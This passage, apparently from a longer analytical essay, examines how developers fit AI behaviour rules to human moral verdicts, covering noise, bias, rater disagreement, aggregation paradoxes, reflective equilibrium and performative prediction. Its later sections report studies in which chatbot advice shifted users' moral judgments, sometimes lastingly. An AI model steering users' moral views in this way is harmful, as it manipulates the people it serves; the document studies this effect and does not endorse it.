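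Repeating scenarios within a session helps measure noise, because people who contradict themselves a few minutes apart have probably not reconsidered the question. Any extra disagreement between sessions could come from a change of mood or a reasoned change of mind. A developer can therefore estimate how much of the instability is noise by comparing the rates of disagreement within and between sessions.

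How often raters change their answers on a retest does not measure bias. Suppose every rater gives their usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers from the same rater will then differ 18% of the time. If the usual answer is right, a majority of 25 raters will be wrong less than once in a million times. If a bias makes everyone's usual answer wrong, raters will still change 18% of their answers on a retest, but the majority will almost always be wrong.

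### Order and wording

Weinberg disagrees with McIntyre about what psychological experiments show. He thinks they have found substantial noise in philosophical verdicts, and he sums up the lesson as "more noise means simpler curves". His evidence includes effects of wording, font and the order in which people read cases. In one study he cites, people were less convinced that the person in a Gettier case lacked knowledge if they had first read about someone with a justified but false belief.

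Whether an order effect acts as noise or bias depends partly on how the developer runs the survey. Suppose raters score the adoptee's case 8 points too low when they read about a violent ex-partner first. If everyone reads the cases in that order, the average is 8 points too low. If half the raters read them in the other order, the effect looks like random variation between raters, but the average is still 4 points too low. Shuffling the cases shows the developer that order matters, but it produces the right average only if the errors in different orders cancel.

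Other influences push verdicts in one direction whatever order the cases come in. Weinberg describes experiments in which people were more willing to say that someone knew what an action would cause if the result was bad than if it was good. The effect could be strong enough that people on the whole attributed knowledge even in Gettier-style cases. A rule that depends on whether a user knew that an ex-partner was in hiding could pick up this bias if the cases mention what happened afterwards. Weinberg treats the effect as a possible source of noise, but a shorter rule wouldn't correct it if the rule still depended on what the user knew. Leaving the outcome out of the cases might correct it.

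Many studies of wording show each version to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't by themselves accurately estimate the size of wording effects. If 60% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 50% of another group approve under a different wording, between 10% and 90% of people might change their answers if they saw both versions, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the different wordings to the same people. Some people would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same, so a developer would also have to repeat each version to separate the effect of wording from noise.

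The way researchers ask for a verdict can also reverse it. In six studies with a total of 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that which of two acts people judged morally better could depend on how they were asked, even when the methods should have been equivalent. Adding participants would make each result more precise but wouldn't remove the reversal. Both orderings can't be right, so at least one method must be biased. In the 2025 survey that led to its Model Spec revisions, OpenAI had people rank four candidate answers to each prompt. If people had scored each answer separately, some of the answers might have come out in a different order.

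Calling any of these effects an error requires a moral judgment. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of research on irrelevant influences, points out that the claim that a factor is morally irrelevant belongs to a moral theory. Some factors, such as the order of the cases, seem irrelevant on almost any theory, but the relevance of others, such as whether the user is a relative, is open to dispute.

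### When a simple rule exposes a bias

Williamson's best reply to McIntyre is that a simple theory can't fit every false verdict, so some will stand out. Whether this happens depends on how many cases the bias affects. Suppose the correct score is again 50 in each of 20 cases, and the developer adopts a rule that gives every case the average of the 20 scores. A bias adds 30 points to some cases. With 25 raters per case, noise moves each case's score up or down by about 4 points.

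| Cases with the bias | Score under the simple rule | Gaps between raters and rule, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 53 | Two cases 27 points above, eighteen 3 points below |
| 10 of 20 | 65 | Ten cases 15 points above, ten 15 points below |
| 20 of 20 | 80 | None |

When the bias affects two cases, they are clearly outliers, and the simple rule is only 3 points off. A rule with an exception for each would fit them and hide the bias. Williamson's advice works here even though the error is a bias, which adding raters would not remove.

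When the bias affects ten cases, the developer can see two groups but can't tell which one has the wrong scores. If all ten biased cases involve someone in an official role, adding a short clause about officials will make the rule fit both groups. That rule will also do well on held-out cases, because the new raters defer to officials too. A penalty for complexity wouldn't keep the clause out, since it improves the fit so much. When the bias affects all 20 cases, the simple rule fully reproduces it, and the developer sees no sign of a problem.

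Even a clear outlier may be correct. Two cases that really deserve a score of 80 would produce the same gaps as two cases with a bias of 30 points. A developer can therefore use a simple rule to find verdicts to check, but needs other evidence to reject them.

The developer in this example can at least tell that a 27-point gap is too large to be noise, because enough raters gave graded scores to estimate the noise. Weinberg complains that philosophers rarely have such information. They mostly record whether a theory gets each case right, so they can't say how much better a theory must fit to justify an extra condition. They instead judge which theory is better overall, and he warns that these judgments may be as noisy as the verdicts and especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. He recommends collecting graded responses so that philosophers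 can use statistical methods of model selection.

### Choosing a remedy

A developer who suspects an error in the verdicts has several remedies to choose from, and each suits a different source of error.

| Source of error | How it may show up | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lapses | The same person gives different answers to the same case | More raters |
| A leaning within one group | Other groups give different average scores | Different raters |
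| Wording, order or method | Scores change when the developer changes the presentation | Reworded or reordered cases |
| A heuristic that nearly everyone shares | Possibly not at all in the scores | An argument about the source of the verdict |

Using different raters helps only if their biases differ. If half of 24 raters lean 10 points too high and half lean 10 points too low, their average is off by about 4 points, but if all 24 lean the same way, it is off by more than 10. We also can't tell from a difference between groups which group is biased, or whether they just have different values.

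Research on Gettier cases shows the limits of this remedy. Weinberg and two colleagues reported preliminary evidence that verdicts on these cases might vary between cultures. Weinberg acknowledges that later studies instead found a fairly stable tendency to deny that the characters had knowledge. Williamson adds that professional philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match those of lay people fairly well. This agreement is evidence against a bias peculiar to one culture or profession, but everyone could still be relying on the same faulty heuristic.

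Rewording a case can identify the feature that raters are responding to. In the process server case, the developer could write a second version in which a friend of the person suing delivers the same papers. Suppose 100 raters score each version, and the scores average 70 for the process server and 45 for the friend. Noise alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points, so the official role evidently matters to the raters.

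That result doesn't settle whether the role should matter. Some of the difference could be justified because a process server usually has no personal quarrel with the person named in the papers, while a friend of the person suing might. The developer could test this explanation by asking raters about a process server who has already delivered the papers and wants to find the person again. If raters still give a score of about 70, they are probably responding to the job title, since the court no longer needs the papers delivered. The developer would then have a specific reason to distrust the original verdict, which a larger survey or a shorter rule could not have provided.

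## Whether fitting verdicts requires a moral truth

The calculations about noise and bias gave each case a correct score, such as 50 out of 100, and measured how far raters strayed from it. In practice, nobody can look up the correct score for helping a reporter find an official's home. A critic of the analogy can object that a label is noisy only if a correct label exists, and that hard moral cases may not have one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label. It treats disagreement as useful information when annotators, the people who label the data, have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Verdicts on the reporter's case depend on such beliefs. If the case has no true label, the verdicts contain no noise in this sense, and a rule that matches all of them isn't fitting errors.

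Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a verdict can be a mistake by the rater's own standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) defines an annotator's individual truth as the label that person believes to be correct, and separates it from the item's ambiguity, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary noise. If a rater who always refuses such requests once clicks "help" by accident, that verdict is noise whether or not moral truths exist. But lapses don't explain why some raters consistently help the reporter and others consistently refuse, so the objection needs a different answer for disagreement between people.

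### Learning without a target

Statisticians can define overfitting without assuming that any correct label exists. In the standard theory of learning from examples, an unknown target function labels each example, and the learner tries to approximate that function. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) tried to assume almost nothing about the target. They called this agnostic learning because the designer does not assume that the labels have a simple explanation. Their model closely follows earlier work by David Haussler.

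Agnostic learning assumes only that pairs of cases and labels (x, y) come from one stable joint distribution. The same case may have different labels on different draws. The designer chooses a loss function, such as 1 when a rule disagrees with the label and 0 when it agrees, and a comparison class T of rules. Let opt(T) be the lowest expected loss that rules in T can achieve. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule h for which

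E[loss of h] ≤ opt(T) + ε.

Kearns and colleagues compare h with other rules because its nearness to a target "may be impossible or undefined".

The guarantee for a finite class of rules needs little change, and calculating it doesn't involve moral truth. Suppose every rule's training error is within ε of its true error. The chosen rule, which has the lowest training error, may look up to ε better than it is, and the best rule may look up to ε worse, so the chosen rule's true error is at most 2ε higher than the best rule's. Covering errors in both directions means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). With 2^20 rules and 95% confidence, 2ε is about 0.19 for 1,000 verdicts and 0.06 for 10,000.

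Agnostic learning still requires independent examples, so it doesn't help with collections of hard cases. Kearns and colleagues also give evidence that finding a nearly best rule can be computationally infeasible, even when each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A developer who tries a few dozen wordings therefore can't be sure that any of them is close to the best available.

### Nine raters and a divided population

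*Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, by Kearns and Schapire, describes an earlier model that also allows the same input to have different labels. One of its examples is weather prediction, where the available measurements don't determine what the weather will be. Similarly, a description of the reporter's request doesn't determine the verdict, which also depends on who is judging.

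Suppose 60% of a population would refuse the reporter and 40% would help. A rule to refuse matches what 60% of people would do, and no single answer can match more. If a developer asks nine people at random, there is about a 27% chance that most of them will favor helping. That chance falls to 15% with 25 people and to about 2% with 101.

Now suppose the developer collects 50 different requests from reporters, each of which divides the population 60 to 40 in favor of refusing. A separate panel of nine judges each request. A long rule has one provision per request, and each provision follows its panel's majority. On average, about 13 of the 50 provisions will give the answer most of the population rejects. A short rule refuses all 50 requests.

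| Rule | Average agreement with the panels | Average agreement with new people |
|---|---|---|
| One provision per request | 66% | 55% |
| Refuse all 50 | 60% | 60% |

The long rule is overfitted because it matches these panels instead of the population they came from. This doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake or any verdict to be false. The short rule does better because the population leans the same way on all 50 requests, and a developer who pooled the 450 verdicts would almost certainly discover this.

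Disagreement among raters also limits how well any rule can score. The rubrics from Hitzig and colleagues matched individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time, well below the rubrics' agreement with the crowd's combined ordering. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a rubric that picks one winner can't match raters who chose differently. In a population split 60 to 40, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, while a rule that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. The rule needs no special moral insight to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

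### Choosing whose verdicts to predict

This definition of overfitting doesn't measure whether a principle is morally better. If a developer rewrites a rule and its agreement with held-out verdicts rises from 55% to 60%, the new rule predicts that population's verdicts better, but it may not be a better principle. If the verdicts had come from Kant's neighbors, adding a clause about the superiority of husbands would probably have raised agreement. Agnostic learning applies to that population as well as to any other, because it doesn't assume that a true principle produced the labels.

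The developer also has to decide which population to predict. Suppose 70% of people in one country would help the reporter, but only 45% in another. The majority of the combined population favors helping if the first country makes up more than a fifth of it, and refusing if it makes up less. The weights that correct an unrepresentative collection of cases can also adjust a panel of raters to resemble any population they were drawn from, but no statistical method can determine which population should count.

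That choice is a moral one. A developer might count the verdicts of the system's users, the citizens of one country, everyone alive or the people a rule affects. These groups have different interests in the rule about finding people. People who want to find someone will be well represented among users, but a woman hiding from an ex-partner may never use the system. A rule could predict users' verdicts perfectly and still be unfair to her, and more verdicts from users wouldn't reveal the problem.

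OpenAI required the participants in its survey to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. The company acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias. Giving American participants less weight could correct for their overrepresentation, but it couldn't supply the views of people who don't read English.

The choice of raters can greatly affect which AI-generated images are judged harmful or biased. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated safety reviews by pools of raters from different demographic groups. Women flagged more harmful content than men in every category, by 9 to 14 items, and flagged most of what men flagged. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items as biased that other groups had marked safe. White raters didn't flag 17 items that non-White raters considered biased. The study describes the White raters as "missing" these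 items, which assumes that the others were right. They may well have been, but the difference in numbers doesn't show that.

### When majorities contradict themselves

So far, each case has had a majority answer that a rule could match. When verdicts are logically connected, a consistent rule may not be able to match them all. Suppose a developer asks three raters about the reporter, and all three accept the same test: the system should help if the public has a legitimate interest in reaching the official (p) and a visit to the official's home would not endanger anyone (q).

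| Rater | p: legitimate interest? | q: no danger? | p and q: help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions and a majority rejects what they jointly require, so no coherent principle can match all three majority verdicts.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In their example, most judges find that a contract was valid, and most find that the defendant's behavior would breach such a contract, but most also find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit show that the conflict can be even sharper with three conditions. Employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority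 accepts each of three claims: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of the claims, so they all vote against buying the device.

Noise doesn't cause the dilemma, which can arise even when each rater always gives the same answers. If the population is split evenly among the three views in the table about the reporter, a random panel of three will produce the contradiction 22% of the time, a panel of nine 57% of the time, and a panel of 101 more than 99% of the time. Adding raters reduces noise, but here it makes the contradiction more likely. The dilemma doesn't depend on bias either, since the three views don't all lean in one direction.

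List and Pettit prove that changing the voting method won't solve the problem in general. They consider procedures that meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for every combination of judgments that individual people could consistently hold.
- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the same pattern of support always produces the same collective answer.

No such procedure can guarantee collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything they imply, so a group has to give something up. It can try to bring members' views closer together through discussion, though this may fail. It can let one person or a small body decide, as company directors do. It can vote only on the conditions and accept whatever follows, in which case the system helps the reporter even though two of the three raters would refuse. Or it can require more than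 a simple majority.

List and Pettit report that a group judging three connected propositions avoids contradictions if it accepts only what more than two-thirds of its members support. In the reporter's case, no answer has that much support, so the group would decide nothing. A committee can sometimes leave a question open, but an AI system has to give the reporter some response.

Developers run into this difficulty only when they collect connected judgments. If a survey recorded only the final verdicts on the reporter, it would show two of three raters in favor of refusing, and a rule could match that. But surveys that also collect reasons can produce conflicts. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, a full rubric from Hitzig and colleagues calls for both avoiding unrequested religious commentary and including relevant Islamic context. These demands needn't come from conflicting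 majorities, because only the participant who wrote a suggestion scored it. The condensed rubrics avoid conflicts by keeping a few highly rated, compatible items, but the team says this often favors the dominant views among participants.

The dilemma also shows a difference between a predictor and a principle. A statistical model can correctly predict that majorities will accept p, accept q and refuse to help. A principle that gave those answers would be incoherent, because its reasons would require helping. A developer who keeps adding clauses to the principle therefore can't remove the last disagreement with the majority without making the principle inconsistent.

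### Disagreement that remains after clarification

It is harder than it seems to measure how often raters really disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) analyzed 5,475 ratings that 1,095 participants gave to 1,761 pairs of prompts and AI responses. They rated qualities such as helpfulness and sensitivity on five-point scales. Ratings of the same pair differed 85.3% of the time.

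The 85.3% figure counts any difference in scores, and an average of 3.1 people rated each pair. Suppose everyone holds the same view but gives the matching score only half the time, and otherwise scores one point too high or too low with equal probability. Three raters would then give different scores 84% of the time. The figure is therefore compatible with either deep moral conflict or general agreement and careless scoring.

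*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about whether AI outputs are safe. Annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. A majority vote treats all three alike, although better training helps with misunderstanding, clearer wording helps with ambiguity, and different values call for deliberation about whose views to include.

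Ambiguity is hard to separate from a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy asking for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification would have to favor somebody's understanding of those words. The phrase "could reasonably accept" in the short rule about finding people has the same problem. A developer could add that people must accept being served with court papers, but that would settle the moral question about the process server instead of explaining what the rule already meant.

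Some disagreement survives attempts at clarification. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), a study of annotation in general, researchers used about 50 pilot examples to find gaps in their guidelines and revised the guidelines before five people labeled each item. All five gave different labels in about 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreements reflect real differences over borderline items, not unclear guidelines. The 1% figure gives this modest support, since it doesn't count items on which the annotators split three to two.

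Collecting more ratings doesn't make disagreement disappear either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as ratings accumulated, and that noise alone couldn't explain it. Persistence by itself would be weaker evidence, because a steady split of 60 to 40 could mean that people hold two settled views or that everyone is undecided and refuses 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish these possibilities.

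Expertise may not produce agreement where values differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes the disagreement to the psychiatrists' different frameworks and describes it as normative. A developer who replaced lay raters with experts in such a case might get better-informed verdicts but still have no single answer to fit.

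### Keeping the whole distribution

A developer can try to predict how the verdicts divide instead of reducing them to one label. The best prediction depends on the loss function. If the loss counts disagreements, the best prediction for the reporter's case is the majority answer, "refuse". If the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability of refusal and each person's answer (1 for refusing, 0 for helping), the best prediction is 0.6. Its average loss is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for predicting a certain refusal.

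Learning with Disagreements, a series of shared research tasks, scores predictions in a similar way. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, one of its measures is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. In the reporter's case, predicting that everyone will refuse gives a distance of 0.8, while predicting a 70–30 split gives 0.2. A rule can also overfit by this measure, for instance by predicting the exact split in a panel of nine.

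Oesterling and colleagues model each annotator separately. Their method first marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, then fits a simple rule that treats the text as safe unless some of those concepts count against it. The fitted rules predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. On human safety ratings, the method revealed systematic differences between demographic groups that a majority vote would have hidden. Each rule has a definite target, the labels one annotator would give, so it can be overfitted even if that annotator's views correspond to no moral truth.

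Keeping conflicting preferences in the full rubrics didn't help Hitzig and colleagues predict the crowd's ordering. But their test combined everyone's rankings into one, so a rubric couldn't score higher for representing a minority.

A developer who knows the distribution must still decide how the system should act. Helping 40% of reporters at random would reproduce the split, but it would treat identical requests differently and agree with people only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always refusing. Knowing the split could instead lead the developer to look for another option, such as forwarding a letter to the official. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting different values. Several defaults may work well for tone or political balance, but they work less well for the official's address, because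 the official bears the consequences of whichever default the reporter uses.

### Three meanings of an overfitted principle

Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of what people think. They can call a principle overfitted when matching past verdicts has made it worse at predicting those facts. Powers uses the term this way but leaves aside how anyone could check the predictions. For a realist, new verdicts are evidence only if raters are reasonably good at recognizing the moral facts.

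Constructivists think that people build moral principles instead of discovering them, as on Dworkin's constructive model. They therefore can't call a principle "overfitted" to mean that it is a bad estimate of a moral truth. They could still use the word for a principle with clauses that none of its general reasons support, such as the exception for marrow patients. To find such clauses, a developer would ask what justifies each one, not how well it predicts a new panel's verdicts.

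If a developer wants public acceptance, a principle is overfitted when it suits the people surveyed but not the wider public. Agnostic learning fits this aim best, since the target is the public's verdicts. But acceptance also depends on what people think of the rule and the process behind it. OpenAI says a key goal of its survey was to make its decisions about model behavior more legitimate. It also warns that an update process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. A rule with 50 provisions could predict people's verdicts well and still seem arbitrary to them.

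The three views also differ about the contradictory majorities in the reporter's case. A realist can infer that at least one of the majority verdicts is false and look for the mistake. A constructivist has to decide which conviction to give up and needs moral reasons for doing so. A developer seeking acceptance will disappoint a majority either way, since two-thirds of people will object to the answer if the rule states both conditions and leads to helping the reporter, and two-thirds will object to the reason if the rule leads to a refusal by denying one of the conditions. Before adopting the rule, that developer would need to ask people about its wording as well as its answers, because people may approve of one but not the other.

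## What happens when the verdicts change

Showing people a proposed rule can change their verdicts. A rater who wanted the system to help the process server may reconsider after reading that it should help only where the person sought could reasonably accept the purpose. The guarantee for a finite class of rules, which assumes fixed labels, doesn't allow for this. Verdicts can change in at least four ways:

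- A rater revises a verdict after seeing a principle that conflicts with it.
- Grading one case after another changes the standard the rater applies.
- A system in use changes what people think is right.
- A society's views change over the years, whether or not the system had anything to do with it.

These changes can last and can move many verdicts in the same direction, unlike the random inconsistency that retests reveal. A developer who notices one has to decide whether to fit the rule to the old verdicts or the new ones.

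### Revising verdicts to fit a principle

People who use reflective equilibrium revise some of their verdicts on purpose. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences with known logical relations. A simulated person accepts some of these sentences as commitments, which can include verdicts on cases, and also holds a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The person tries to maximize the score

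Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory agrees with the current commitments. Account falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person hasn't accepted. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the person drops or reverses an initial commitment, but adding new commitments doesn't reduce it.

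The person alternates between two steps. In one, they keep their commitments and choose the theory that gives the highest Z. Faithfulness doesn't affect this choice because it doesn't depend on the theory. In the other, they keep the theory and choose the commitments that give the highest Z, and systematicity doesn't affect the choice. They stop when neither step changes anything. The process always ends because Z never falls and the pool allows only finitely many combinations.

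One of the paper's examples has five initial commitments and two rival principles, all written as bare symbols. The rule about finding people can give them meaning. Suppose the first principle is "help whenever the search serves a legal claim". It implies that the system should help a worker owed wages, the process server and the tenant, and should not refuse a violent ex-partner who has filed for custody. Suppose the second is "help if and only if the person sought could reasonably accept the purpose", and that it implies helping the tenant and the marrow patient, and refusing the violent ex-partner and the process server. The simulated person starts with the five verdicts in the table, which neither principle fits completely.

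| Initial verdict | After settling on reasonable acceptance | After settling on legal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worker owed wages | Dropped | Kept |
| Help the process server | Reversed | Kept |
| Help the tenant | Kept | Kept |
| Refuse the violent ex-partner | Kept | Reversed |
| Help the marrow patient | Kept | Dropped |

In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the person first adopts the equivalent of reasonable acceptance, with the verdict on the worker as a second principle, and then reverses the verdict on the process server to match. Theory and commitments now agree perfectly, but the person still removes the second principle, because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss in account. Finally, the person drops the verdict on the worker, which the theory no longer implies. This reduces faithfulness, but faithfulness has a weight of only 0.10.

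The process could equally have ended with the legal-claims principle, because the first step was a tie that the computer broke at random. Both end states have the same Z, and in both the theory agrees with every remaining commitment. The same five verdicts can lead to a perfect fit with a rule that means refusing process servers or with one that means helping violent ex-partners. A developer who reported only the final fit would hide that just three of the original verdicts survived in each case.

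Beisbart and colleagues also ran the procedure from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs it reached the highest Z available from that starting point, and in 75% of those the theory and commitments agreed completely. The procedure is therefore good at raising Z, but Z doesn't measure whether any verdict is true. The procedure also removes contradictions. In another example, a person with inconsistent commitments gives up the one that is hardest to combine with the rest, but that isn't always the false one.

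Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, since a higher weight for faithfulness preserves more of the initial commitments. They also warn that if each person can choose the weights, the method may seem arbitrary. Setting the weights after seeing the results would hide adjustable parameters, in the way Norton describes.

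### Grading that changes the standard

Raters can also change their standards without having any principle in front of them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and settle on criteria while thinking aloud.

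Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require this only of most items. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said about a criterion for hashtags.

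This was a small study of a technical task, so it can't show how often raters change their moral standards. It also doesn't show why the two participants changed their standard for proper nouns. They may have realized that "every" was stricter than they had ever wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model usually produced, and their grades would look the same either way.

Drift also leaves a collection with verdicts from two standards. Suppose a developer collects 200 verdicts, and halfway through the raters adopt a new standard that would change the verdict in 20% of cases. A rule that follows the new standard perfectly will contradict about 20 of the first 100 verdicts. A longer rule could match all 200 by using incidental differences between the early and late cases, but it would do worse on new cases. Held-out cases drawn at random from the 200 would contain the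 same mixture, so even the rule that follows the new standard would appear wrong about 10% of the time. The developer could have raters grade the early cases again if the standard has settled.

Later work mostly builds changing criteria into the process. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds grading criteria during a model's training by comparing pairs of answers. The lists of criteria grew as new errors appeared, and came to include some against gaming the grader, such as a penalty for listing too many things. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a loop in which one language model uses a rubric to predict experts' comments and another revises the rubric where the predictions fail. The experts' comments stay fixed, so this is closer to ordinary curve fitting. *RubricCraft* (2026) audits the written criteria while keeping the grader the same, and cites the study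 by Shankar and colleagues as its closest precedent.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes the expanded criteria as more comprehensive and resilient. That is plausible when the new criteria catch clear faults, such as claims without evidence. It would be harder to show for a criterion about when to help someone find an ex-partner, because people disagree about which answers are faulty.

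### Advice from AI systems

A deployed system can also change people's views by advising them. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment with 1,851 US residents. Each read an answer from ChatGPT that argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and then judged one of two trolley cases. The analysis covered the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its supposed source. In the footbridge case, the advice determined which view the majority took. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

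Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made without it still varied with the advice they had read. The size of the effect is less certain, because the analysis left out 59% of the participants, and people who remembered the advice may have been the ones it influenced most. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 participants in all, in which ChatGPT's advice had effects similar to an expert's. The advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

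Newer experiments use more ordinary situations. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 189 people about dilemmas such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 when it would sell for $300 online. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. In a second study, 490 people first consulted a chatbot that gave either useful answers or useless ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to manage an unhelpful project team. People trusted the useless chatbot less, but its later moral advice changed their judgments as much as the useful chatbot's did.

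Two preprints from 2026 suggest that such changes can last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from overall well-being. Each group moved toward its chatbot's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and by 0.98 in their inclination toward well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.53 means that a random member of the rules group would score higher on rules than a random member of the other group about 65% of the time. The same 20 dilemmas appeared in every round, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

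*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 young adults, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Participants rated on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and neither had moved back two weeks later.

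This design makes it hard to separate persuasion from noise. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme on a second occasion, even without any attempt at persuasion. If the average rating is 6 and ratings of the same act correlate at 0.8 between occasions, acts first rated 3.2 will average about 3.8 the second time, and acts first rated 7.5 will average 7.2. The control conversations don't remove this problem, because the researchers didn't sort those acts by their initial ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

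Other evidence suggests that the effects of advice may not last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that a robot's advice changed people's choices, but that people often moved back toward their initial preferences after hearing an alternative. Most of these experiments also used one-sided advice. They show that a system can influence moral verdicts, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. A developer who tests a revised rule on existing users should at least consider that the earlier rule may have helped form their opinions.

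### Fitting a rule to opinions it has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper replaces the fixed source of examples in ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. A common response is to refit the model each time its use changes the data. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces gives back the same model.

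Let s be the strictness of the rule about finding people, from 0 if the system never refuses to 1 if it always does. Suppose that people living with a rule of strictness s would, on average, prefer a strictness of

0.3 + 0.5s.

A developer starts at s = 0, where people prefer 0.3, and sets the rule to 0.3. People then prefer 0.45. After the next two revisions they prefer 0.525 and then 0.5625. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, where people prefer the strictness they have. At 0.6, a survey of new raters who also live with the rule would show a perfect fit. But people without the rule would have preferred 0.3, half as strict.

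Stability isn't guaranteed. If each unit of strictness raised the preferred strictness by a full unit, the rule would go from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 and on to its maximum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting reaches a stable point when the distribution doesn't respond too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), many online-learning methods also approach a stable point. This result applies to methods whose excess error over the best fixed model grows more slowly than the number of cases.

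Slower revision doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a method that penalizes large jumps between one model and the next. If the developer moved the rule only halfway to the preferred strictness each time, its strictness would go from 0 to 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35, and would still approach 0.6.

A stable model may not have the lowest error, even when the error includes the model's own effects. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction, and their formula can also describe verdicts on the reporter. Suppose 60% of people would refuse the reporter if a system predicted an even split, and each percentage point the system predicts above 50% adds 0.3 points to the share who refuse. The stable prediction is about 64%, which matches the share who then refuse. The prediction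 with the lowest average squared error is 75%, although only 67.5% of people then refuse. Its error is lower because the higher prediction enlarges the majority, which makes individual verdicts easier to predict.

A developer who counted this effect as a success would have an incentive to make people agree with one another. Aiming only for stability avoids that incentive but guarantees little. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable points lead to the model with the highest error, when the error includes the model's effects. Even a model that did well on both measures could have done so by changing people's opinions for the worse.

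### Correction or corruption

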